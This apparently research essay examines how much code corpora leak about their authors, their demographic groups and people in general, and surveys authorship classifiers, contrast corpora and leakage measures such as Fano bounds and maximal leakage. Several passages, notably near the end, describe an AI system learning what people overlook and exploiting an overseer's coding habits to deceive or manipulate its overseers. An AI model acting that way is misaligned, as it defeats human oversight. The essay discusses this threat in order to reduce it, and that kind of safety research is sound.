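Other research on gender in programming uses names, activity and contacts instead of code. *Worldwide Gender Differences in Public Code Contributions* (2022) infers gender from the names attached to commits, the saved changes in a project's history, to compare how much women and men contribute. *Gendered behavior as a disadvantage in open source software development* (2018) describes a random forest that predicts gender from people's activity and contacts with moderate accuracy. Its best predictor was the number of female collaborators. A developer can remove this information by leaving out names, profiles and project history.

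The same is largely true of personality. In *Links between the Personalities, Styles and Performance in Computer Programming*, Karimi, Baraani-Dastjerdi and colleagues (2016) surveyed 65 student programmers and found that those more open to experience tended to read and understand code before changing it, but a finished program rarely shows the order in which its author worked.

### Skill

The evidence on skill is modest but more trustworthy. Yasir and Kabir (2022), in *Exploring the Impact of Code Style in Identifying Good Programmers*, defined good programmers as those who reached the third round of Google Code Jam. In 2016, 296 of the more than 11,000 people in the qualification round got that far. They described each C++ solution with 30 measures of layout and vocabulary and trained a separate classifier for every contest problem.

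That last choice largely solves the problem of repeated authors. Yasir and Kabir used only solutions to the small version of each problem, and a contestant normally has just one per problem. The classifier for a given problem therefore had little chance to recognize a person from training. It also couldn't use the subject of the code, since everyone had solved the same problem.

Their best classifier had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.695. This is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen good programmer a higher score than a randomly chosen other contestant, so guessing would give 0.5. The classifier identified 65% of the good programmers and correctly rejected about 64% of the others. At those rates, if applied to everyone in the 2016 qualification round, it would identify about 190 of the 296 good programmers, but it would also wrongly select about 4,000 people who didn't get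 that far. The code contains some information about skill, but far too little to judge an individual.

It is unclear how much of the information about skill would survive canonicalization. Yasir and Kabir did not use syntax-tree features, and canonicalization would remove many of the measures they used, such as the share of tabs or comments. Others, including nesting depth and the number of functions, would survive conversion to a syntax tree, though a compiler might change them. Yasir and Kabir also found that contestants fell into four clusters based on where they put braces and whether they indented with tabs. Good programmers were spread almost evenly across the clusters, so the most visible layout habits seem to have little to do with skill.

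Abdullah's 74.5% accuracy in predicting skill is harder to interpret. The label is the highest rating a participant ever reached on Codeforces, so a program that someone wrote as a beginner may count as the work of an expert. Such mislabeling would lower the accuracy, while the random split may have raised it.

Predictions of country and gender still lack a convincing test on new authors. None of these studies tries to predict age or native language, or measures how much compiled code reveals about an author's group. Native language could be easy to detect in some programs, because error messages written in Portuguese, for example, survive compilation.

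### Which AI model wrote the code

Public repositories now contain a good deal of AI-written code. Its origin matters for a plan like STEM AI, which rules out models of other AI systems as well as people.

Tihanyi and colleagues built their JavaScript dataset by giving 20 language models the same 250 programming tasks and collecting ten programs per task from each. They trained their main classifier, built from the code model CodeT5, to identify which of the 20 models wrote a program. The paper's abstract gives its accuracy as 88.5%, but the detailed results give 86.0%; chance is 5%. The difference probably comes from numerical precision, because the training time listed with the lower figure matches a faster, less precise method that the researchers say lowers accuracy by one to three percentage points.

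Mangling the programs, which shortens the names in them, lowered accuracy only to 83.6%. Tihanyi and colleagues list separate training times for the mangled code, so the adversary was adaptive, with a classifier retrained on that code. They conclude that the classifier relied on deeper features than names and formatting. To support this, they measured how much programs overlap in data flow, or how variables depend on one another. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical overlap was 0.35 to 0.46 for two programs by the same model and 0.11 to 0.31 for programs by different models. A compiler preserves much of a program's data flow, so this trace might survive in IR. But mangling usually leaves message text and the names of library functions unchanged, and these may account for some of the 83.6%.

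Repeated tasks are a problem here, much as repeated authors are with human code. Each model had answered each task ten times, and Tihanyi and colleagues don't describe holding out whole tasks for testing. A test program could therefore have had several very similar programs by the same model in the training set. When they tested a classifier for five OpenAI models on 500 programs written for new tasks, accuracy fell by only 1–2%. This suggests that repetition wasn't the main reason for the high accuracy, though they didn't repeat the check with all 20 models.

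Related models are harder to tell apart. A classifier based on BERT identified the right model 97.9% of the time among five models from different families and 90.2% of the time among five from OpenAI. Most of the errors were between closely related models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

All of these classifiers identify individual models. A test of whether AI-written code in general differs from human code, however, should use models that were absent from training. Tihanyi and colleagues mention earlier experiments that separated AI-written from human code with about 92% accuracy, but all the AI-written code came from GPT-4. Those classifiers may have learned features specific to GPT-4 and might fail on code from other models. An auditor would have to repeat such tests regularly, because developers release new models every few months.

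### Rewriting human code with a language model

A developer could also use a language model as the scrubber, asking it to rewrite every program in the corpus to remove the human authors' habits. Where the original program and the instructions leave a choice open, the result depends on patterns the model learned in training. Given the function `foo`, for example, a model might rename `ret` to `status`, drop the needless `else` and change "oops, bad input" to "Error: value out of range". The rewrite would still reflect the programmer's decision to print a message, even though the model chose the new wording.

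If *Y* is the original author, *X* the original program and *Z* the rewritten one, then

*I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)*

where *I* is mutual information. Rewriting can't add information about who the author was, because the model has only the program to work from. But the inequality doesn't show that rewriting removes any. In the experiment by Pordanesh and Tan, a classifier trained on ordinary code could still trace most of the working rewrites to the right repository.

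The inequality also doesn't limit what the model adds. The model adds its own stylistic patterns and perhaps, since it learned from human writing, traits that all people share. It can also add the habits of a chosen group. Abdullah fine-tuned a language model called T5 to rewrite Codeforces programs in a more maintainable form, using examples by programmers of intermediate skill. For programs from the "steady GDP" countries, the examples came from those countries, and for all other programs they came from the "high GDP" group. A rewriter that learned this task perfectly would make every program look like the work of an intermediate programmer while preserving the difference between the regions. In practice, many of the rewritten programs didn't compile, so a developer would also have to check that each program still works.

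People can also influence AI-written code through their prompts. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026) examines how gender cues in a prompt affect the quality of the generated code. If such an effect exists, a program written entirely by AI can contain group leakage about the person who requested it. Using one fixed prompt for the whole corpus would remove this source of variation, although the original programs would still differ.

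If a single model rewrites every program, tests for authors or groups within the corpus will miss the model's own traces, because traces present throughout the corpus don't help a classifier tell one program from another. A system trained on that corpus would still learn the rewriter's habits as the normal way to write code, and might pick up its other traits too. To find these traces, an auditor could have a second model rewrite a sample of the same programs, train a classifier to tell the two versions apart, and test it on programs it hasn't seen in either version.

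## Anonymity of individuals and knowledge of people in general

Tests for authors and groups compare people with one another, so they can't detect what everyone in a corpus has in common. But a system could use those shared traits to predict people it has never encountered. *Aggregate leakage* is information in a corpus about people in general, regardless of who wrote each program. A corpus can have a lot of aggregate leakage and no identity leakage, or the reverse.

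### Two artificial corpora

Suppose 100 people each run a random program generator 100 times. The first line of each program prints a number identifying the person who ran the generator, so an optimizer can't delete the number as unused. An authorship classifier can get 100% accuracy just by reading this number, compared with 1% by chance. Yet a system trained on these 10,000 programs would learn almost nothing about how people think or behave.

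Suppose 100 programmers each write the same 100 payroll and calendar programs. A scrubber replaces the 100 versions of each program with one of them, which makes all the programmers' folders identical. No adversary can then identify a folder's author with better than 1% accuracy, however much data or computing power it has. But a system trained on these programs could still learn that people work for money, mostly during the day, and usually rest two days in seven. It could also learn that they expect extra pay for working at weekends, fall ill, and have children, and that many stop working in their sixties.

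An auditor who measured only authorship would reject the random programs and approve the payroll programs, but a developer who wants a system without human models needs the opposite decisions.

### Why author labels miss shared traits

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues selected features by information gain, the mutual information between a feature and the author, so a feature with the same value for every author scores zero. If every author calls the loop counter `i`, the selection drops that feature, even though it reveals a convention that nearly all programmers know. It also drops the feature if all the authors follow the convention equally often, say in 90% of their loops.

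A feature that varies equally for every author can sometimes help identify them when combined with other features, but a feature that never varies can't. Suppose two authors both use tabs in half their files and long names in half. If one always combines tabs with long names and the other always combines tabs with short names, neither feature alone identifies the author, but the two together always do. A better classifier would find this pattern, but it still wouldn't measure what the two authors share, because the labels only distinguish one author from the other.

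### Privacy for individuals

The best-known formal definitions of privacy have the same limitation, because their inventors wanted to protect individuals without preventing research on populations. In its original form, *k-anonymity* requires each person's record in a table to match at least *k* − 1 others in all identifying details, such as age and postcode. If five patients' records match, nobody can tell which record belongs to whom. But if all five patients have diabetes, anyone who knows that a certain person is among them learns that this person has diabetes.

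Horlboge and colleagues adapted the idea to code. Because a real tool can't be expected to produce exact ties between authors, they also defined a weaker property, *k-uncertainty*, which requires the classifier's confidence in the true author to be within a small margin of its confidence in at least *k* − 1 others. They turned this into a score from 0 (no protection) to 1 (*k*-anonymity). The payroll corpus would score 1, because a classifier can't distinguish authors whose folders are identical.

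*Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of an analysis. Let *X* be a corpus, *X′* the same corpus without one author's programs, and *M* a randomized procedure such as training a model. For every set of possible results *T*, differential privacy requires

*P(M(X) ∈ T) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> P(M(X′) ∈ T) + δ*

and the same with *X* and *X′* exchanged. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, including an author's code can make any result at most about 11% more likely. This guarantee hardly affects what the system learns about shared habits. If 10,000 people have written payroll programs and nearly all of them include sick leave, removing one person changes nothing.

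Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020), in *Attribute Privacy*, stress that differential privacy is meant to allow learning about people in general. They give the example of a medical study that finds a correlation between smoking and lung disease. Even if the study is differentially private, anyone who knows that a participant smokes can infer that the participant has a higher risk of lung disease. They also note that the guarantee extends to groups only if the group is small compared with the dataset. It therefore can't cover a trait that everyone in the corpus shares.

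### Hiding a property of the whole dataset

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two ways to protect facts about a dataset as a whole. *Dataset attribute privacy* hides facts about the dataset itself. For example, a hospital may not mind people knowing how common a disease is in the population, but want to hide how common it is among its own patients. *Distributional attribute privacy* hides facts about the population the data came from, such as the demographics of the customers a company targets. This second kind is closer to the concern about human models, which is what a system learns about people outside the corpus.

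Both definitions start with a list of secrets, arranged in pairs that can't both be true, such as "most patients have the disease" and "most patients don't". For each pair *s<sub>i</sub>* and *s<sub>j</sub>*, and for every distribution θ that the data might have come from, dataset attribute privacy requires

*P(M(X) ∈ T | s<sub>i</sub>, θ) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> P(M(X) ∈ T | s<sub>j</sub>, θ) + δ*

Someone who sees the result can then hardly tell which of the two secrets is true. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) applies the definition to advertising, where the secret is the share of an audience with some sensitive attribute. The calculation measures how much a published figure, such as the rate at which viewers buy the product, could differ between an audience in which everyone has the attribute and one in which nobody does.

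Attribute privacy could in principle cover a fact like "people get extra pay for weekend work", but somebody has to list the secrets in advance, and nobody can list everything that code might reveal about people. Hiding such facts can also conflict with the purpose of the data. A payroll program computes weekend pay, so understanding the program includes knowing the rule. Zhang and colleagues offer an efficient method for hiding facts about a dataset, which adds random noise to simple statistics such as averages, under assumptions about how the data are distributed. Their general method is usually too slow to run. Neither method is close to something a developer could use when training a language model on code.

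*Distribution inference* is the same problem from the attacker's side. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and Evans, 2021) defines it as a game between a trainer and an adversary. Both players know two variants of a public distribution. In one example, the data are a company's emails, 80% of which are negative in tone in one variant and 50% in the other. The trainer secretly picks a variant, samples a dataset from it and trains a model. The adversary examines the model and guesses which variant it was trained on. The adversary's *advantage* is how often it guesses a given variant when that variant is correct, minus how often it guesses the same variant when the other is correct. An advantage of 0 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect.

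Suri and Evans knew of no effective defence in 2021 against attacks that infer statistical properties of a training distribution. Differential privacy doesn't help, because the adversary isn't interested in individual records. Deleting the sensitive attribute doesn't help much, because other attributes correlate with it. They add that such attacks are hard to distinguish from the ordinary purpose of machine learning, which is to capture statistical properties of a distribution. Aggregate leakage is harder to remove than identity leakage for the same reason. Developers rarely need a system to identify a program's author, but the program needs some facts about people to serve its purpose.

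The game can be adapted to test for aggregate leakage by making one variant human code and the other code produced without people. It helps to first know what human programmers have in common.

### Habits that programmers share

Code is surprisingly repetitive. In 2012, Hindle and colleagues found that a simple language model needs about three to four fewer bits per token to predict Java than to predict English, which makes Java 8 to 16 times more predictable. They called this property the *naturalness* of software. Some of this repetition could come from the simple grammar of programming languages rather than from people. Casalnuovo (2018), in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, adjusted for grammar in several ways and found that Java was still more repetitive than English. Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*,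 report that deleting keywords and punctuation from the code, and the corresponding function words from the English, widened the gap from roughly 2–5 bits to 4–8.

Comparing two ways of writing the same thing separates human choice from grammar more directly. In *Do Programmers Prefer Predictable Expressions in Code?*, Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2020) took expressions from popular Java projects and rewrote them without changing their meaning, for example from `a + b` to `b + a` or from `a <= b` to `b >= a`. They used a language model trained on other projects to measure the *surprisal* of each version, −log<sub>2</sub> *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to a token. If programmers had no shared preferences, neither version should have higher surprisal on average.

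The programmers' own versions were less surprising to the model. For swapped sums and products, the typical difference was 0.75 bits per token, so the model assigned the original about 1.7 times the probability. For swapped comparisons, the ratio was about 2.3. Adding extra parentheses had a much smaller effect, and removing unnecessary ones made no significant difference. The project style guides the researchers found contained almost nothing about operand order, so house rules are unlikely to explain the preference.

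The 2019 paper also describes a survey in which 60 people, most with several years of programming experience, chose between pairs such as `new byte[10 + length]` and `new byte[length + 10]`. Their choices matched the language model's 61.9% of the time, against 50% by chance. The majority's choice matched the model's on 80% of the swapped comparisons but only half of the lines with added parentheses. The pairs were among those with the largest differences in surprisal, so agreement on ordinary code would probably be lower. The 2020 paper reports better agreement with a stronger language model.

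These preferences may reveal something about how people think. In *Does Language Model Surprisal Measure Code Comprehension?*, Casalnuovo, Devanbu and Morgan found that people take longer to answer questions correctly about the more surprising of two equivalent programs. Programmers may be choosing what is easier to read, or what is easier to write. A system trained on the code would learn the preferences but not necessarily the reason for them.

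Mistakes are another shared habit, and a more worrying one, because knowing what people overlook helps in deceiving them. In *Bringing Structure to Naturalness*, Pârtachi and Sugiyama (2025) compared the syntax trees of Java methods before and after someone introduced a bug, and found that the frequencies of node types differed significantly. They also trained a classifier to recognize bug-introducing changes from the trees. Its more sensitive version caught 50% of these changes in one project and 71% in another, but at least three quarters of its warnings were false. The trees therefore contain some information about where people make mistakes, but this classifier extracted little of it.

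*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) reports that bugs that programmers introduce by accident are harder for automatic testing tools to find than bugs planted by a program called LAVA. One likely reason is that programmers have already fixed many of their more obvious mistakes, so the bugs left in published code are disproportionately those that people tend to miss.

### Facts about people in the subject matter

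Most of what the payroll corpus reveals about people comes from its subject, not from anyone's coding habits. Casalnuovo and colleagues describe code as having an *algorithmic channel*, which is what the program computes, and a *natural language channel*, which consists of the names, comments and style that matter only to human readers. Canonicalization targets the natural language channel. Rules about sick leave and weekends are in the algorithmic channel, so even a canonicalizer that removed every trace of style would leave them intact.

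Even fairly technical code can contain facts about people, as payrolls and calendars obviously do. A program that asks for confirmation before deleting a file shows that people click on things by mistake. One that hides a password as the user types it shows that others may be looking. Music compression software uses a psychoacoustic model to discard sounds that people can't hear. This is fairly literally a human model, though a model of hearing is of little use for manipulation. An online shop's code for testing which wording makes more customers buy is much closer to what a developer would want to keep out.

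### What survives renaming and compilation

The table shows what happens to these regularities when a tool replaces all names in a syntax tree with placeholders, and when a compiler produces optimized IR without debugging data.

| Shared regularity | Renamed syntax tree | Optimized IR |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional names, such as `i` for a counter | gone | gone for local variables |
| Variable before constant, as in `x > 100` | stays | mostly gone |
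| Splitting work into short functions | stays | partly gone |
| Round numbers, such as 100 and 1,000 | stays | mostly stays |
| Mistakes that affect the result | stays | usually stays |
| Rules about pay, dates and user interfaces | stays | stays |

Renaming doesn't remove programmers' preferences among equivalent expressions. Casalnuovo and colleagues repeated their experiment with placeholders for names and for most numbers and strings. The model still assigned higher probability to the original sums and products than to the swapped versions. For comparisons the difference was larger than before, with the original about 3.3 times as probable as the swapped version. A compiler removes more of these preferences. LLVM's optimizer normally moves a constant to the right-hand side of a comparison, so `100 < x` and `x > 100` come out the same. If both sides are variables, it may leave them in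 the order the programmer chose.

Names can also be partly recovered from the rest of the program. Casalnuovo and colleagues cite a system that uses language models to restore meaningful names in JavaScript after a tool has shortened them to `a`, `b` and `c`. The system learned the usual names from ordinary code. A system trained only on renamed code would have no examples of those names, although it could still learn which variables play similar roles.

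Compilation also preserves people's shared habits in choosing algorithms. The compiled example in *ViC* (2024) still performs a bubble sort, a slow method that is popular mainly because teachers use it to introduce sorting.

How natural compiled code looks to a language model is not a reliable measure of how much of the human contribution remains. *Empirical Study of Code Large Language Models for Binary Security Patch Detection* (2025) reports naturalness scores, where lower means more natural. The highest score was 4.0 for source code, 5.3 for decompiled code and 8.0 for assembly. But a model trained mostly on source code will score assembly as less natural whether or not the assembly contains facts about people. *Beyond the C* (2022) points out that compilers also add code that corresponds to nothing the programmer wrote. Such code can change the score without removing any human information.

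### Comparing human code with a contrast corpus

Measuring what all programmers share requires comparing their programs with a *contrast corpus*, which is code produced without human authors or human training data. The auditor puts human and contrast programs through the same canonicalizer, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and tests it on unseen programs. If there are equal numbers of both, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and a classifier with accuracy *a* has an advantage of 2*a* − 1 in the sense of Suri and Evans.

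A classifier that is only slightly better than chance on single programs can be highly accurate on a whole corpus. Suppose it is right 51% of the time, with equal accuracy on human and contrast programs. If a corpus contains 10,000 independent programs, either all human or all contrast, a majority vote of the classifier's answers will identify the corpus correctly about 98% of the time. A system trained on the corpus can combine evidence from all the programs in a similar way.

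There are three main ways to produce contrast code:

- *Enumeration* lists every program in a small language, from the shortest upwards. Apart from the design of the language, hardly any human choices are involved, but most of the programs are tiny and pointless.
- *Random generation* can produce longer programs. Csmith, for instance, writes random C programs to test compilers. Its authors chose how often each construct appears, so some of their decisions are in the output.
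- *Superoptimization* searches for the shortest or fastest sequence of instructions that does a given job. An auditor can take a human function and have a superoptimizer find an equivalent one, but usually only if the function is very short.

A superoptimized function does the same job as the human-written one, so a classifier can only tell them apart by how the job is done. This comparison isolates shared style but doesn't measure subject matter, since the superoptimized version of a payroll function still computes pay. Random programs have no human subject matter, so comparing them with human code covers both style and subject matter, but it also introduces many differences that have nothing to do with people.

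In *Synthesizing Benchmarks for Predictive Modeling*, Cummins, Petoumenos and colleagues (2017) asked five developers to judge whether short programs were written by people or by CLSmith, a random program generator. The programs were in OpenCL, a language for graphics processors. A tool had put them in a simple canonical form by removing the comments, renaming everything in order of appearance and making the layout uniform. The developers judged ten programs each and were right 96% of the time.

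That figure doesn't mean the judges recognized human thinking. Cummins and colleagues were unsurprised by it, because CLSmith's programs have obvious giveaways, such as taking a single pointer to an integer as their only input. A trained classifier would find such toolchain artefacts even faster. It could also use program length, the mix of tasks, or whether the program does anything useful. An alien engineer would presumably write useful programs too, so usefulness isn't evidence of information about humans in particular.

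An auditor can remove these giveaways one at a time, retraining the classifier after each change, but it is hard to know when to stop. *Simple generator for compiler stress testing source* (2011) notes that random code divides by zero more often than human code does, and that people use local variables with characteristic frequencies. Preventing division by zero is reasonable, because a program that crashes is useless. But adjusting the generator to use local variables as often as people do would copy a human habit into the contrast corpus, so the classifier could no longer detect it.

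The essay *Human vs automatically generated source code* (2016) argues that anyone who could write a generator whose programs pass for human-written would have a decent understanding of how people write code. A generator whose programs no classifier could distinguish from human code would therefore itself contain much of the information an auditor is looking for.

Predictability can't replace the classifier either. Kambhamettu, Billos and colleagues (2022), in *On the Naturalness of Fuzzer Generated Code*, found that a language model trained on human code predicted the tokens of Csmith's random programs better than those of C programs written by people. A generator that repeats a few constructs is easy to predict, so low surprisal doesn't show that people wrote the code.

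Even a well-designed contrast test gives at most one bit of information per program, because its label is either "human" or "contrast", however much the program reveals about people. A corpus of sorting routines and a corpus of payroll programs could both be distinguished from random code with 100% accuracy, although the payroll programs contain far more information about people. The test can show that human regularities remain, but comparing their amount requires a finer method, such as training models on each corpus.

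### Why code from language models is a poor contrast

Language models are a convenient source for a contrast corpus because they can write any amount of realistic code, but they learned to program from people. Cummins and colleagues also tested programs from CLgen, a neural network they had trained on OpenCL code from 793 GitHub repositories. Ten developers each judged whether ten programs were written by a person or a machine, and they were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. This is probably because CLgen had learned the habits of human programmers. In a separate comparison, more than a third of 10,000 CLgen programs matched programs from standard benchmark collections on basic measurements, such as the number of memory accesses and branches, compared with 0.53% of CLSmith programs.

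If a language model imitated people perfectly, its programs would have the same distribution as human ones, and the best possible classifier would be right 50% of the time at telling them apart. Both corpora would contain the same information about people, but an auditor could mistake the classifier's result for proof that the human code contained none.

A classifier's success at distinguishing human code from a model's code is also hard to interpret. Tihanyi and colleagues could tell 20 language models apart by their code, so each model's code has distinctive patterns. The classifier may be detecting those patterns, in which case the developer would learn little about what people share.

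### Which target fits the concern

The case for excluding human models is mostly about leaks of information about people in general. To manipulate its overseers, a system would need information about what people tend to believe, want and overlook. Evidence that two anonymous programs have the same author would help much less. A developer should therefore worry more about the payroll corpus than about the numbered random programs.

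But identity leakage is a much clearer target, because it is zero when programmers can be identified no better than by chance. All useful code contains some information about people in general, at least that they designed the language and count in tens, so a target of zero for that information would rule out every corpus of human code. The developer has to decide which information matters, and the definition of a human model suggests counting information that helps to predict how people think or behave. A preference for `length + 10` over `10 + length` barely qualifies, while code that tests which wording makes customers buy clearly does. A few such programs may matter more than thousands of sorting routines, so selecting programs by subject could reduce this kind of leakage more than any amount of canonicalization, though it would narrow the corpus.

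Identity still matters if the people who oversee the system have code in the corpus. The system might learn that one of them rarely checks what happens when an input is empty, recognize that person's style in later work, and exploit the oversight. It could do this without the person's name if it could link the old programs to the new ones. The current operators' code is easy to leave out, but it is harder to know who the operators will be in five years, and they may include someone who contributed to a public repository long ago.

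Authorship tests are also easy to run, because labelled data already exist and the chance rate is simple to calculate. If a classifier can still identify authors from their style after scrubbing, individual choices have survived, and the habits that most programmers share probably have too. An authorship test is therefore a useful early warning, provided the auditor checks that the classifier isn't relying on something like a username in a file name. If the classifier fails, shared habits may still remain, because it would fail on the payroll corpus too.

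## Choosing a measure of leakage

After Tigress obfuscated C programs by 30 authors, a random forest that Horlboge and colleagues retrained still identified the correct author of 24.6% of the programs. When they repaired Tigress, accuracy fell to 7.1%. Depending on the measure, 24.6% accuracy means that the code leaks more than half of the information needed to identify its author, or possibly less than a tenth. Only some of the measures can be bounded from above. A developer needs an upper bound to call a corpus clean, because a successful attack shows only the minimum that the corpus leaks.

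### Accuracy above chance and shortlists

Let *A* be a classifier's accuracy among *n* equally likely authors. Its advantage over guessing can be a difference, *A* − 1/*n*, or a ratio, *nA*. With 30 authors, an accuracy of 24.6% is 21 percentage points above chance, or 7.4 times the chance rate. The difference is misleading when there are many authors. With 10,000 authors, an accuracy of 1% is only about one percentage point above chance but 100 times the chance rate. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, prefer the ratio for secrets that are hard to guess before any leak, such as passwords.

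*Top-n accuracy* is the share of programs whose true author is on the classifier's shortlist. Since *n* already stands for the number of authors here, *k* will stand for the number of names on the shortlist, and chance is *k*/*n*. Shortlists help when scrubbed code narrows down the possible authors without identifying one. Suppose the code reveals only which half of the 30 authors a program came from. The best classifier would then name the right author 6.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% by chance. A shortlist of 15 would always include the right author, compared with 50% of the time by chance. Both results are twice the chance rate, but an auditor would need far fewer test programs to detect the second.

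Like any test with a single classifier, both kinds of accuracy give only a lower bound.

### The uncertainty score

Horlboge and colleagues' uncertainty score uses the classifier's confidence in each author instead of its final answer. Let *N<sub>t,k</sub>* be the *k* confidences closest to the one for the true author *t*, including that one. The score is

*u<sub>k</sub> = 1 − (max N<sub>t,k</sub> − min N<sub>t,k</sub>)*

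They set *k* to 5, so a score of 1 means the true author is tied with four others. They suggest treating scores above 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of authors, as adequate protection when the confidences add up to 1. For 30 authors, this threshold is about 0.967.

Their own results show that the score is a poor guide to leakage.

| Programs | Classifier | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
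| Unaltered | forest | 68.8% | 0.840 |
| Unaltered | network | 75.4% | 0.261 |
| Original and normalized | forest, retrained | 53.3% | 0.808 |
| Tigress | forest, retrained | 24.6% | 0.909 |
| Repaired Tigress | forest, retrained | 7.1% | 0.969 |
| Repaired Tigress | network, retrained | 5.8% | 0.938 |

A lower score should mean that authors are easier to identify, but on unaltered code the forest named 69% of authors correctly and its score was 0.84 out of 1. The neural network was slightly more accurate, but its score was 0.26. Normalization lowered the forest's accuracy by 15 points, which should have raised its score, but the score fell. With the repaired Tigress, the forest's score passed the threshold and the network's did not, although the network was less accurate.

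The score is misleading because a forest spreads its votes widely even when it is right. Suppose it always gives the true author 6% of the votes and splits the rest equally among the other 29 authors, who get 3.2% each. It would identify the right author every time, but the score would be 0.97, high enough to count as adequate protection.

A classifier that is confidently wrong can also produce a high score. If it always puts all its confidence in the next person alphabetically after the true author, the true author ties with 28 others at zero and the score is 1, even though anyone who noticed the pattern could name every author. Averaging also hides how much the scores vary. The network's scores for individual programs clustered near 0 and 1, so an average of about 0.5 meant that it could identify some authors almost perfectly and others hardly at all.

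### Mutual information and Fano's inequality

The mutual information between an author *Y* and a scrubbed program *Z* has the same form as the information gain that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used to select features:

*I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)*

With 30 equally likely authors, it can be at most log<sub>2</sub> 30 = 4.91 bits. Calculating it exactly requires the probability that each author would produce each scrubbed program, which nobody knows. But *Fano's inequality* gives a minimum based on accuracy alone:

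*I(Y; Z) ≥ log<sub>2</sub> n − h(A) − (1 − A) log<sub>2</sub>(n − 1)*

Here *h(A)* = −*A* log<sub>2</sub> *A* − (1 − *A*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *A*) is the uncertainty about whether the classifier's answer is right. A wrong answer leaves further uncertainty about which of the other *n* − 1 authors wrote the program. Subtracting both from the initial uncertainty gives the information the code must contain. At 24.6% accuracy this is 4.907 − 0.805 − 3.663, or about 0.44 bits. At 7.1% it is only about 0.02 bits.

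Fano's inequality gives the least information the code could contain for a classifier to reach a given accuracy. The code could contain much more, even if no better classifier exists.

| What the scrubbed code reveals | Best accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| The true author is a little likelier than the other 29, who are equally likely | 24.6% | 0.44 bits |
| The author of 22% of the programs, and nothing about the rest | 24.6% | 1.08 bits |
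| A group of four equally likely authors for each program | 25% | 2.91 bits |

Code with more mutual information can also be harder to attribute. Issa and colleagues retell an example by the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith in which two programs each receive a random 64-bit number. The first prints the number if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the number's first nine bits. The mutual information is about 8.2 bits for the first program and 9 bits for the second. But someone who sees the output can name the number at least one time in eight with the first program, and only one time in 2<sup>55</sup> with the second. Similarly, a scrubber that occasionally misses a signature may look safer, by mutual information, than one that leaves a faint clue in every file.

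Mutual information is also hard to estimate for data as complex as programs. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) reports that older estimators don't scale to such data, and that newer ones based on neural networks have serious biases or very large random errors. Estimates from one popular method cannot exceed log *N*, where *N* is the number of examples it processes at once. The actual leakage can therefore be higher than the estimate.

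### Min-entropy leakage and g-leakage

*Min-entropy leakage* measures how much the scrubbed code improves the best single guess:

*L<sub>min</sub> = log<sub>2</sub>(A<sub>max</sub> / max<sub>y</sub> P(y))*

*A<sub>max</sub>* is the accuracy of the best possible classifier, and the denominator is the accuracy of always guessing the most prolific author. With *n* equally likely authors, the formula becomes log<sub>2</sub>(*nA<sub>max</sub>*). An observed accuracy of 24.6% means a leakage of at least log<sub>2</sub>(0.246 × 30) = 2.88 bits out of a possible 4.91, and an accuracy of 7.1% means at least 1.09 bits. These accuracies come from only 240 test files. If the files were independent, the lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals would correspond to about 2.5 and 0.3 bits.

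Min-entropy leakage is so much larger than Fano's figure because the two measure different things. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019), a paper on estimating leakage from examples, associates mutual information with an attacker who can keep guessing and min-entropy leakage with one who gets a single guess. When all authors are equally likely, min-entropy leakage is never smaller than mutual information, so an upper bound on min-entropy leakage would also be an upper bound on mutual information.

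*g-leakage* generalizes this to adversaries who want something other than the author's name. A gain function *g(w, y)* gives the value of guess *w* when the author is *y*, and the leakage compares the best expected gain with and without the code:

*L<sub>g</sub> = log<sub>2</sub> ( Σ<sub>z</sub> max<sub>w</sub> Σ<sub>y</sub> P(y, z) g(w, y) / max<sub>w</sub> Σ<sub>y</sub> P(y) g(w, y) )*

If a correct name is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, g-leakage is the same as min-entropy leakage. If the guess *w* is a shortlist of *k* names, worth 1 when it includes the author and 0 otherwise, g-leakage is the logarithm of the ratio of the best top-*k* accuracy to chance. A developer could also give a high value to recognizing the few contributors who will later oversee the AI system. Someone still has to choose the secret and the gain function, and neither choice makes the best possible guess easier to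 calculate.

### Maximal leakage

Issa and colleagues wanted a measure that works even when nobody knows what the adversary is looking for. They take every secret *U* that could influence the output *Z* only through the input *X*, calculate how many times likelier a correct guess becomes once the adversary sees *Z*, and use the largest of these ratios. This sounds impossible to compute, but they prove that the result has a simple formula:

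*L(X → Z) = log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>z</sub> max<sub>x</sub> P(z | x)*

The maximum is over inputs that can occur. The result stays the same if the adversary can make several guesses, chooses the secret after seeing the output, or values some correct guesses more than others. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) extends the definition to other ways of rewarding an adversary's confidence, though exact formulas are known only for some of them.

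If the input is the author's identity and all authors are equally likely, maximal leakage equals min-entropy leakage, so the figures of 2.88 and 1.09 bits are minimums here too. An upper bound on maximal leakage would also limit what the code reveals about any trait that depends on who the author is, including traits no auditor has thought of. With a leakage of 0.1 bits, the chance of guessing such a trait correctly can grow by a factor of at most about 1.07. With 1 bit, it can double, so a guess between two equally common countries could go from 50% to 100% accurate. The leakage of at least 1.09 bits at 7.1% accuracy is too high to rule this out.

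Maximal leakage can never exceed the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, so a developer can sometimes bound it by design. The same bound applies to mutual information, min-entropy leakage and g-leakage (if no guess has a negative value), since none of them can be larger than maximal leakage. If a canonicalizer replaces every sorting routine with one of four standard versions, the result leaks at most 2 bits about anything in the original routine, however powerful the adversary. For ordinary code, the same calculation gives a useless bound. A deterministic canonicalizer with a million possible outputs has a maximal leakage of log<sub>2</sub> 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, and most of that may be technical content that the developer wants to keep.

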